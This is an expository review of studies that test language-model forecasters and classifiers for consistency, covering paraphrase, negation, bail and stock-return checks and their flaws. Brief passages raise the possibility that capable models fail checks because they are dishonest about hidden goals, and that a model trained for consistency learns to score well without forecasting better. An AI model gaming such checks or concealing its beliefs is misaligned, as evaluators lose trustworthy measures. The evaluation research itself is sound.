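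### Deaths and casualties

Another printed example is more doubtful than the one about bananas. The original question is whether armed conflicts between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050. Two rewordings refer to fatalities and lives lost, but the third refers to "no less than 100 casualties". Military writers usually count the wounded as casualties too, so a clash that killed 20 people and wounded 90 would make the answer yes for this version only.

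Many people use "casualties" to mean deaths, so a model could reasonably give all four questions the same probability, or give the third a somewhat higher one. The violation is the gap between the highest and lowest of the four answers, so one faulty rewording can enlarge it.

Questions on forecasting platforms are better protected against such misunderstandings. Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria, the conditions for deciding the outcome, to a legal contract. If two people read them carefully and still understand the question differently, one of them may get a poor score through no fault of their own. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus tells writers to define their terms, specify units and write out dates in full. Writers may put some of these details in the fine print to keep the question itself short.

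The questions that Fluri and colleagues print are single sentences without resolution criteria. They leave open what counts as an armed conflict or how to measure exports, so a paraphrase can reasonably lead a model to a different interpretation. A test that reworded the question but kept the same resolution criteria would leave less room for this, although the model could then get most of the meaning from the unchanged criteria.

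Even two perfect paraphrases can have different correct answers if the forecast influences the event. Suppose a bank is healthy but its depositors follow a trusted model's forecasts. If the model publishes a 95% chance of collapse, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it publishes 2%, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast is accurate once published, so the model could answer 95% to one wording and 2% to the other without making a mistake. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not account for forecasts of this kind. The problem hardly affects the 2023 results, since GPT-4's answers were not going to change whether people ate Cavendish bananas, but it would matter for a model that governments or investors followed.

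### Training for one check at a time

A developer who wanted a consistent forecaster could train it to pass the known checks. To test whether this would also improve its performance on other checks, Fluri and colleagues used prompting as a low-effort substitute for training. They told the models to write down the opposite of each question first and to consider both together. The prompt also stated that if the answer to the question was p, the answer to its opposite had to be 1 − p.

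With this prompt, GPT-4's strong negation failures fell from 10.9% (19 pairs) to 2.9% (5 pairs), but its strong paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% (13 questions) to 17.3% (18 questions). The researchers see this as a small piece of evidence that improving on one check does not necessarily make a model more consistent in general.

The evidence that the prompt harmed GPT-4 on paraphrases is weaker still. An increase of five failures out of 104 questions is within the range of chance, and at a temperature of 0.5 paraphrase failures fell from 15 questions to 10. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they rose at both temperatures, from 30.8% to 41.3% and from 22.1% to 26.0%. None of the four paraphrase comparisons shows an improvement as large as GPT-4's on negation at temperature zero, where about three quarters of the failures disappeared.

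Fluri and colleagues also tried to reduce paraphrase failures. They told the models to restate each question in a short, standard form and answer that instead. If all four wordings led to the same standard form, the answers should agree. This did not work, and GPT-4's failure rate rose from 12.5% to 14.4%. The models often wrote different standard forms for the same question, and the researchers suspect that the complicated instructions also made the answers worse.

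Invalid paraphrases would limit the success of any such method. A careful model should not treat a question about "100 deaths" as equivalent to one about "100 casualties". A model trained to do so would score better on the check by ignoring a distinction that sometimes matters.

### Rewording a human rights case

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In the test, the model was given a list of facts for each case and estimated the probability that a violation had occurred. It was a small classifier built on LEGAL-BERT, a 2020 language model that reads legal text but does not write any. It agreed with the known outcome in 82% of cases. It found 93% of the violations, and 81% of the violations it predicted were real, so it predicted violations about 15% more often than they occurred.

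Fluri and colleagues picked 500 cases and had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact at a time. In the first experiment, they chose ten facts at random from each case and got three rewordings of each fact. They skipped very short facts, which are hard to paraphrase, and the opening fact, which is nearly the same in every case. The classifier was very consistent and changed its decision only where its original probability had been close to 50%.

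In the second experiment, the researchers reworded the fact with the highest attention weight. These weights determine how much each fact contributes to the classifier's result, and the researchers could read them from inside the model. The rewording changed the prediction in 50% of the cases where the classifier had predicted no violation. Changes in the opposite direction occurred in only 7% of cases.

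This imbalance is evidence about the classifier, because rewordings that garbled the facts at random would probably have weakened some applicants' cases and strengthened others. The classifier already leaned toward finding violations, and unfamiliar wording seems to have pushed it further that way. GPT-3.5-turbo may also have tended to make the facts sound more serious, which readers could check by comparing the texts.

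Fluri and colleagues print one set of rewordings that shows what such readers would have to watch for. The original fact states that the second applicant inherited several plots of land in another village and sold them. One rewording puts the land in another town and changes "several" to "a few". Another calls the second applicant the "secondary petitioner". These changes are unlikely to matter to the human rights question, but the rest of the file still uses the word "applicant", so a reader might wonder whether the petitioner is someone else. A paraphrase has to preserve the meaning of the whole case, and a person who compares only the two versions of a single fact cannot fully judge whether it does.

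The researchers write that they verified the rewordings by hand. The first experiment used 30 rewordings per case and the second used three, which comes to 16,500 for 500 cases. Reading them all at one minute each would take 275 hours, and a human rights lawyer might need more than a minute for each.

Choosing the fact with the most attention also makes mistakes in rewording more serious. If the classifier has correctly identified the fact that decides the case, even a small change to that fact can change the right verdict. The search for extreme failures in chess could not produce invalid pairs, but this search targets the sentences where a careless synonym is most likely to produce one. The search could have gone further, because the researchers selected facts by attention and not by how much the rewording changed the result.

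### Can a worse criminal record help a suspect?

Fluri and colleagues needed no paraphrases for their other legal test. They used data that the news organization ProPublica had collected to investigate bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo a suspect's sex, age, current charge, number of prior convictions and number of juvenile charges, and asked whether the suspect should be released on bail until trial.

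For each of 1,560 suspects, the researchers created five milder and five worse records. They changed one or two entries at a time, by adding or removing earlier offenses or switching the current charge between a felony (a serious crime) and a misdemeanor (a lesser one). The rule was that a worse record must never improve a suspect's chances.

At temperature zero, GPT-3.5-turbo broke this rule for 78 suspects, or 5%. The paper's main text describes these as cases in which a worse record turned a denial of bail into an approval, but the appendix shows that this happened to only three suspects. Another seven went from an approval to a denial when their record got milder. The remaining violations involved answers in which the model was undecided or left the matter to the judge. At a temperature of 0.5, there were 21 violations, including one full reversal in each direction.

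Counting the undecided answers requires the extra assumption that "undecided" lies between "no" and "yes", where Fluri and colleagues place it. On that scale, a change from "no" to "undecided" favors the suspect, even though the suspect's record is worse. This ordering makes sense if "undecided" expresses a mild willingness to release the suspect. If it only means that the model declined to judge, it does not belong between "no" and "yes", and the two answers do not contradict each other. The ten full reversals do not depend on this assumption.

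The checks do depend on the rule itself. The contradictory World Cup forecasts could not both be right, but whether two bail decisions can both be right is a different kind of question.

A defender of the rule can point out that the two suspects differ only in their criminal records. People disagree about whether bail decisions should aim to protect the public, make sure that suspects appear in court, or reflect the seriousness of the charge. An additional conviction counts against release on all three views, so the result doesn't depend on how much weight each aim deserves. A judge who broke the rule would also have to tell a suspect in jail that one more conviction would have set them free. Fluri and colleagues call such a decision "definitely unfair and illogical" and consider even one such case unacceptable in a real court.

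But a legal system could break the rule without contradicting itself. A county might reserve supervised release with drug treatment for repeat offenders, on the theory that they need it most. Someone with two convictions could then qualify for a form of release from jail that is unavailable to someone with one. The policy may be unwise, but a judge who followed it would be applying the law correctly in both cases.

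The altered charges raise a further doubt, because a worse charge does not always mean a more dangerous suspect. A judge might reasonably worry more about a misdemeanor assault on a partner who lives with the suspect than about felony check forgery. If switching the charges produced such a pair, a denial for the assault and an approval for the forgery would be sensible. Even if the rule is true, the inputs might not fit it.

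Fluri and colleagues chose bail over a similar test in which models predict reoffending. They explain that an extra crime could conceivably, though it is unlikely, lower the true probability of reoffending for someone whose record is already long. But if bail should depend only on the risk that a suspect poses, the same doubt applies to bail. The rule that an extra crime should never help a suspect get bail is more certain than the equivalent rule for predictions only if we add the moral premise that nobody should benefit from having committed a crime. In their blog post, Fluri and colleagues present the bail test as an example of "simple moral rules", and say that a model that fails it has not robustly learned human values.

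The rule that a worse record never helps a defendant is therefore a legal and moral assumption, although few people would reject it for prior convictions. If an extra conviction causes a reversal, at least one of the model's decisions is wrong by a standard that nearly everyone shares, but a reviewer needs to look more closely at the two crimes when the reversal comes from a different charge.

The test still has the advantage that nobody needs to know whether either suspect should get bail, which is the question on which judges disagree. As the blog post points out, simple moral rules are much more useful for comparing decisions than for judging a single one. Passing means little, however, because a model that refused bail to everyone would never fail. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low failure rate to the small number of entries in each record, which makes it easy for a model to follow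 a simple rule.

### Vetting the violations instead of the paraphrases

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their manual checks may have missed some unsound paraphrases. For better models, they propose accepting looser checks and having people or trustworthy models review the violations afterwards.

In the 2023 forecasting test, the vetters read at least 312 of GPT-4's rewordings, three for each of 104 questions, before they knew which ones would lead to violations. If they had vetted only the violations, they would have read just the 13 sets of questions on which GPT-4 failed strongly, with much more time for each. In the human rights test, lawyers could have studied the changed verdicts and ignored thousands of rewordings that made no difference.

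Vetting at this stage can only remove false alarms. An invalid paraphrase can also hide an error, leaving no violation to inspect. If a space agency has scheduled a Mars landing for 2035, a model should give a higher probability to a landing by the end of 2035 than to one before 2035. A tester who mistakes the two questions for paraphrases will record a pass when the model gives them the same probability.

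Vetters who know that the model failed may also read the questions differently. Almost any two sentences differ in some way, so a vetter who wants to defend the model can usually find a distinction, while one who hopes to expose it may overlook a real one. Mixing in some sets that the model passed, without telling the vetters which they are, would reduce this risk. Replacing the human vetters with a model, as later forecasting checks do for much of the work, saves time, but it is unclear how to tell whether that model understands the wording better than the one under test.

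False alarms may also have more serious consequences as models become more capable. Fluri and colleagues think GPT-4 failed because of flaws in its knowledge and reasoning, and almost certainly not because it was lying to serve hidden goals. They expect more capable models to fail less often, and they expect those failures to be a better sign of dishonesty. A tester who acted on that expectation could mistake an honest model for a dishonest one because a paraphrase used "casualties" instead of "deaths".

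## Forecasting at scale: questions written by models and events with known logic

Fluri and colleagues checked a few hundred forecasting paraphrases by hand, which would take too long for a test with thousands of tuples. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had a language model write and vet the questions. They also examined whether consistent forecasters are more accurate, and whether making a forecaster more consistent improves its forecasts.

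### From a question to a score

Each question has a title, a body that explains how to decide the outcome, and a resolution date. The researchers collected over 500 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, all due to resolve between May and mid-August 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check that each question was clear and that its title and body agreed, and kept the 242 that passed.

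Models wrote another 2,621 questions based on news articles from July and August 2024. Most articles cover things that happened, so nearly all the answers would be yes. To balance this, GPT-4o wrote variants with different names and places. For example, it turned a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. A model with internet access looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5%.

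GPT-4o then expanded these base questions into tuples. A negation pair needs only one base question, but other checks combine two, which can produce questions few people would ask, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows. GPT-4o therefore rated 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. GPT-4o wrote the title and body of each new question, and a program worked out the dates.

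In another call, GPT-4o checked whether each tuple had the intended logical structure and rejected those that did not. The forecaster under test answered every question in a separate query, so it could not adjust its answers to fit each other. Most forecasters received 5,000 tuples, 500 for each of ten checks. The table shows five of these checks. F(P) is the forecast for event P.

| Check | Questions | Consistent forecasts satisfy |
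|---|---|---|
| Negation | P; not P | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P; Q, which is equivalent to P | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence | P; Q, which must happen if P does | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| Conditional | P; Q given P; both P and Q | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| Expected evidence | P; Q; P given Q; P given not Q | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

The other five are rules for "and" and "or" and a longer version of the conditional check with three events.

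### What the verifier rejects

The instructions for verifying consequence tuples tell GPT-4o to reject a pair if deriving Q from P requires any additional assumption. They include seven worked examples.

| P | Q | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer can receive emails | It is connected to the internet | Accept | Email requires the internet |
| The ground is wet | It is raining | Reject | The ground can be wet without rain |
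| It is daytime | The sun is up | Reject | The statements are equivalent |
| At least half of all people live in Asia by 2050 | Asia has at least 3 billion residents | Reject | This assumes a figure for world population |
| A crewed Mars mission or a new Starship launch happens in 2025 | A crewed Mars mission happens in 2025 | Reject | A launch alone would make P true |
| An epidemic, defined as over 15 cases per 100,000 people in two weeks | An epidemic, defined as many cases in a short time | Reject | Q is only vaguer |
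| The same epidemic | An epidemic with a threshold of 10 cases | Accept | Over 15 cases is also over 10 |

The first example does not meet the prompt's own standard. A computer on an office network with its own mail server can receive emails without an internet connection, so a careful forecaster could break the rule without making an error.

By contrast, rejecting the Asia example is correct but makes little difference to the test's soundness. Half of humanity could live in Asia without the continent having at least 3 billion residents only if the world's population were below 6 billion, so a forecaster who broke this rule would almost certainly have made a real error, which the test will now miss. The daytime example doesn't affect soundness, since equivalent statements do imply each other. GPT-4o rejects such pairs because they belong in the paraphrase check.

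How well the verifier works is unclear, because Paleka and colleagues report neither how many tuples it rejected nor any human audit of the ones it accepted. The error rate below 5% measures errors in the outcomes of the base questions, not in the logic of the tuples. They did review generated questions themselves and used their comments to improve the prompts. But the same model wrote and verified the tuples, so it may have overlooked the same distinctions both times.

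Some of the base questions printed in the appendix have flaws that would carry over into tuples. In one, the title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but the body accepts a landing up to December 31, 2030. A paraphrase based on the title and another based on the body would have deadlines a year apart. Another question first defines a successful winter harvest in India as yields that at least match the five-year average, then as production at least 5% above that average. A forecaster who expects a harvest 2% above average could defend either a high or a low probability, even if nobody rewords the question.

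### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

The 2023 tests measured each kind of violation differently, which made the checks hard to compare. The negation test also gave forecasts of 50% and 60% the same score as forecasts of 89% and 1%, because each pair's total is ten points away from 100%. Paleka and colleagues instead treat forecasts as prices and calculate how much a trader could earn from inconsistencies between them.

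A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If prices stayed fixed, a trader who found one could earn any amount by placing larger bets. The researchers therefore imagine a market whose prices move as the trader buys and sells. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to b earns ln(b/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm.

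Suppose a model gives 70% to a question and 40% to its paraphrase. The trader moves both prices to 55.5% and earns

if the event happens: ln(0.555/0.7) + ln(0.555/0.4) = −0.232 + 0.327 = 0.095

if it does not: ln(0.445/0.3) + ln(0.445/0.6) = 0.394 − 0.299 = 0.095.

No other price guarantees more, so the violation is 0.095. For any two forecasts p and q of the same event, it is

V = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

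The negation check uses the same formula, with q replaced by 1 minus the forecast for the opposite event.

A tuple fails if V is at least 0.01. A forecaster reaches roughly this level by giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, or 50% and 60% to two paraphrases of the same question. Paleka and colleagues say they had to set the threshold somewhere, and illustrate it with a forecaster who gives the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

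The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 59% for two paraphrases pass, with a violation of 0.008, but forecasts of 1% and 5% fail, with a violation of 0.016. This is reasonable for real paraphrases, since 5% is five times 1%, but it also means that small errors in wording are more likely to make correct forecasts fail. If a Mars landing has a 1% chance before 2035 and a 4% chance during 2035, the correct forecasts are 1% for "before 2035" and 5% for "by the end of 2035". A model that gives these forecasts fails if the two questions are wrongly treated as paraphrases. It would have passed under the threshold of 20 percentage points used in the 2023 tests.

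### Why merging two forecasts helps, and when it stops helping

Squared error gives a simpler proof that inconsistency is costly. Let p and q be two forecasts of the same event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Write m for their mean, (p + q)/2, and d for half their difference, (p − q)/2. Then p = m + d and q = m − d, so

(p − y)² + (q − y)² = (m − y + d)² + (m − y − d)² = 2(m − y)² + 2d².

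The term 2(m − y)² is the total error if the mean replaces both forecasts. Using the mean therefore cuts the total by 2d², which equals (p − q)²/2. This amount does not depend on y, so the improvement is certain before anyone knows the outcome. For forecasts of 70% and 40%, the reduction is 0.045. The total falls from 0.45 to 0.405 if the event happens and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it does not.

Replacing forecasts of 70% and 40% for the same event with their mean of 55% is sure to improve only their total score. If the event happens, 70% was a better forecast than 55%, and the gain comes entirely from raising the 40%.

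Now suppose the two questions differ in meaning and have separate outcomes, y and z. The same algebra shows that using the mean for both cuts the total error by

(p − q)²/2 − (p − q)(y − z).

The second term is zero if the outcomes agree, but it can outweigh the first if they differ. In the earlier example, a question about 100 deaths was wrongly paraphrased as one about 100 casualties. Suppose a model gives 40% for the deaths and 70% for the casualties, and a clash then kills 20 people and wounds 90. The original forecasts have a total error of 0.25, and merging them raises it to 0.505.

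If the forecasts for two different events equal their true probabilities, p and q, then y − z averages p − q, so merging the forecasts adds (p − q)²/2 to the expected error. Merging would have reduced the error by the same amount if the questions had been equivalent. If the forecasts are imperfect but in the right order, merging helps on average only when the gap between them is more than twice the gap between the true probabilities.

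The guarantee extends to more complicated rules. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) builds on a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues to prove that moving a set of inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent set reduces total squared error in every outcome that the rules allow. The guarantee fails for the clash with 20 deaths and 90 wounded because the false paraphrase rule does not allow that outcome. Dragonevskiy requires equal forecasts only for wordings that the people deploying a model have declared equivalent. If they are mistaken, the proof no longer applies.

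### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A more consistent forecaster would not necessarily be more accurate, even if repairing an inconsistency always helped. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The second column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass.

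| Check | Always 50% | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional with three events | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on "P and Q" | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "P or Q" = P + (Q without P) | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P + Q = "P or Q" + "P and Q" | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
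| Expected evidence | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Limits on "P or Q" | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All checks combined | Fails | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes most of the checks trivially, as it did the simple ones described earlier, but it fails the conditional check, which multiplies probabilities. Its answers imply a 25% chance that both events happen, but it states 50%, a violation of 0.07, which is seven times the threshold.

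On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster fails by always answering 50% also have the three highest correlations with accuracy. This may be because uninformative answers near 50% make a forecaster look good on the easier checks. The platform questions fit this explanation less well, since one of the three checks has a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy there.

These numbers come from at most 14 forecasters built on eight language models, some tested both with and without written reasoning. Even if all 14 were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The figures of 0.13 for paraphrase and −0.36 for negation are therefore compatible with no relationship, and the corresponding figures for platform questions are only just significant. The conditional check is more convincing because its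 correlation is high on both sets of questions.

Better models may also simply be better at everything. The researchers found that Brier scores correlated with error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, at 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency score correlated only slightly more strongly with Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49. A second measure of violations, based on how far forecasts stray from what random sampling error would allow, correlated at 0.85 and 0.66.

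Invalid tuples could have weakened the correlations, because failing an invalid check is not a sign of poor forecasting. Better models may even fail invalid paraphrase checks more often, if they notice more differences in meaning between the questions. The published results do not show whether this contributed to the weak correlation for paraphrases.

### How often a reasoning model failed

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, failed more than half of the negation and paraphrase checks.

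| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% |

Newer models have long outperformed o1-mini. The failure rates look worse than those from 2023 partly because the threshold is stricter. Paleka and colleagues do not report how much o1-mini's answers varied when they repeated a question verbatim, so randomness may explain some of the failures.

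GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model without this training, failed only 27% of the paraphrase checks on news questions. Its answers may have been steadier, or they may not have reflected differences in meaning that affected o1-mini's answers. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to read the tuples on which the models disagreed.

The researchers also released 3,000 tuples based on 900 questions about events before 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it failed 49% of the negation checks, 37% of the paraphrase checks and 66% of the conditional checks.

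### Repairing forecasts

The trader's calculation also produces a set of consistent prices, such as 55.5% in the example above. Paleka and colleagues used these prices to build a forecaster that corrects itself. It writes a question related to the original, forecasts both, and replaces its original forecast with the consistent price. It can then repeat the procedure, using the corrected forecasts as inputs.

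Repaired forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the original forecasts are 50% for a question, 60% for its paraphrase and 70% for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Repairing the question's forecast combines the first two numbers and gives about 55%, while repairing the first paraphrase's forecast combines the last two and gives about 65%. Repeating the repair brings the two forecasts closer together.

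The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini failed three of the checks on news questions before and after four rounds of repair. Its Brier score is in the last column.

| Check used for repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 98% | 0.202 |
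| Expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 87% | 0.173 |

Repairing negation and paraphrase errors nearly eliminated them but made the conditional failures more common. Accuracy improved in two cases and worsened in two. The researchers conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks, and that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well without forecasting better.

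The worse Brier scores are compatible with the proof because they cover only the original question, while the proof guarantees a lower total error across both questions. Suppose a model gives an event 90% and, after misreading the negated question, gives the opposite 50%. The consistent price is 75%. If the event happens, the squared error on the original question rises from 0.01 to 0.0625, although the total error on the pair falls. Repair can therefore make good forecasts worse if the model handles the rewritten questions badly. A faulty rewrite would have the same effect even if the model understood both questions.

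Repair also removes justified differences between forecasts along with unjustified ones, and it is expensive. Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would take 49⁴, or almost six million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini.

### Training for consistency

Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to avoid guaranteed losses on negations and on questions asked in different formats. The training nearly eliminated inconsistency on negations, but two of the first four runs collapsed. Some of the resulting answers were close to 50%, while others were extreme and consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on facts with known answers largely fixed the problem. In ten new runs, accuracy on facts outside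 the training set averaged 85%, compared with 83% for models trained without the consistency penalty. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability.

Repair without training had mixed results. Making the original model's forecasts consistent raised its accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered it on reworded pairs from 50.0% to 46.8%. Accuracy here is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, and the squared-error proof does not cover that measure. If a model gives 60% and 20% to two wordings of a true statement, the first answer is on the right side. Replacing both answers with their mean of 40% puts both on the wrong side, although it lowers the total squared error from 0.80 to 0.72.

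One of Dragonevskiy's experiments dealt directly with invalid checks. A small neural network chose which inconsistencies to bet on, and half of its options were decoys whose supposed logical relation was false. Although the decoys were unlabeled, the network learned to place 75% of its bets on the genuine options. But it learned from profits that a program calculated using the true relations, and testers who write questions in ordinary language often lack such a program.

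It may be safer to train models for accuracy and gain consistency as a result than to do the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for forecasting real outcomes correctly. Its consistency violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark fell, even though the training did not target them.

### Events whose logic is known in advance

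In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) avoid needing a verifier by building their questions from a single number, a stock's return on the next trading day divided by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60 trading days. They sort this number into one of four bins (below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above). Any selection of bins defines an event. Excluding the impossible event and the certain one leaves 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events, and a program can determine exactly how they are related.

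The study relies on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A set of forecasts fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Instead of choosing particular rules to check, Andrews and Sarkar therefore search for the most profitable Dutch book across all 14 forecasts. They choose stakes b₁, …, bₙ to maximize the profit in the worst outcome:

maximize over b the minimum over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

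Here pᵢ is the forecast for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if outcome j belongs to that event and 0 otherwise. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The probabilities of the two narrow ranges add up to 0.7833, which is less than the 0.8167 for the wide range. A trader can buy a third of a unit on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, the trader receives a third and owes a third. Otherwise the trader receives and owes nothing. The trader keeps 0.0111 in every case.

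The profit also measures how much the forecasts must change to become consistent. At least one forecast must move by the size of the profit, and none has to move by more. Raising both narrow forecasts by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes them add up, which would be impossible if every change were smaller than 0.0111.

### Results for 15 models

The study sampled two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. The models received the previous 60 daily returns but usually not the company's name. In the basic test, they answered each of the 14 questions in a separate session, as if different users had asked. Across all variations, the study collected 365,100 responses.

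The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To make Mistral's forecasts for a stock consistent, at least one of them had to move by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-OSS-120B had a lower average than several newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistencies were small but too large to come from rounding to four decimal places, which could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

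Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings by consistency and accuracy nevertheless had a correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in consistency, but only 32 in accuracy. Some models may have seen the actual returns during training, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so randomness explains little of its inconsistency. When the researchers asked it all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. The model could evidently give consistent answers when it saw the questions together, though this does not show that its forecasts were more accurate. Linking two stocks or several days, by contrast, increased the inconsistency.

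### When irrelevant context is not quite irrelevant

The researchers also added short notes from the person asking for the forecast. Most of the seven notes significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Even notes saying that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70% had an effect.

The largest increases came from a user who felt optimistic "about this" and from one who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. These two notes are weaker evidence of error because their meaning can differ between sessions. A user who says 70% when asking whether a stock will fall into a bin disagrees with one who says 70% when asking whether it will stay out of that bin. A forecaster could reasonably give each opinion a little weight in its own session, and the resulting probabilities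 would add up to more than 100%.

The coffee and the phone battery do not have this problem, since neither is evidence about a stock. A news headline from the same day could be evidence, but it was identical for all 14 questions and should have changed the forecasts consistently. Instead, it too increased the inconsistency. Even when the logic of the events is fixed, a check is therefore sound only if the forecaster has the same relevant information each time.

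### Certainty against range

With bins of stock returns, nobody has to judge whether a model has written a correct negation, but the bins must still cover every possible outcome. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns two, five or ten years ahead, they told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed. Without that assumption, a company could disappear and have no return, so a good forecaster's probabilities for the four bins would add up to less than 100%.

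Using fixed templates narrows the test. Andrews and Sarkar note that their results give no direct evidence about other subjects. Testers could apply the method to any well-defined quantity, such as the Cavendish's share of banana exports, by asking whether it will be below 40%, between 40% and 50%, or higher. But the templates cannot test whether a model gives the same answer when a question is put in unfamiliar words, or whether its forecasts reflect the fact that one political event makes another impossible.

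Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write new resolution criteria for each combined question. They considered instead quoting the original questions in full and stating how to combine them, for instance by asking whether both events will happen. They decided against this because the unnatural format might change how models forecast, and because they wanted future tests to be able to use looser relations judged by an advanced model. Quoting the originals would have made the logic of negations, combinations and conditional questions certain on almost any subject, as long as each original question had only one reasonable reading. It would not have helped with paraphrases, where the wording has to change.

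## Language tasks: how many reported violations were real

Paleka and colleagues had a model vet their forecasting questions and did not report how many violations a person would have confirmed. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* gives that count for common language tasks. In this 2025 study, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 consistency checks and read almost a thousand of the violations themselves.

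### Thirty-six rules, four tasks

The researchers searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that stated explicit rules of this kind for language software. They collected 191 different rules and built 36 of them into a program called LLMorph. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, models from 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have long surpassed. For each task, they drew 1,000 texts at random from a dataset with known answers. The checks did not use these answers.

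| Task | What the model does | How LLMorph compares answers | Tests violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Answers a question from a given passage | Similarity score | 12% |
| Inference | Decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Exact match | 17% |
| Sentiment analysis | Scores how positive a text is | Difference between the scores | 25% |
| Relation extraction | Names the relation between two people or things in a text | Similarity score | 32% |

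Across all tasks, the models violated the rules in 18% of tests, or about 99,000 times. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%).

The rates for individual rules ranged from 0% to 80%. Under one rule with a rate near zero, if a statement implies two others, the model must not call those two contradictory. This rule is easy to satisfy because "neither" is also an acceptable answer. Under the rule with the 80% rate, swapping two names in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, must reverse the relation.

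Another LLMorph rule requires a model to give the same answer when it receives the same text twice. The models broke this rule in 10% of tests and the paraphrase rule in 17%. The two figures cover different mixtures of tasks, but they suggest that about half of the paraphrase violations could have occurred without any rewording. In Fluri and colleagues' forecasting test, the share was about a fifth.

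### Who wrote the rewrites and who compared the answers

Ordinary code applied 15 of the rules, such as adding spaces or changing capital letters. Hermes 2 applied the other 21, including paraphrases, synonyms and misspellings. Its prompts contained a few examples of the desired change and were the same for every task. The researchers did not formally validate the rewrites, though preliminary tests looked reasonable to them. They thought GPT-4 might have done better, but OpenAI limited how many requests they could send.

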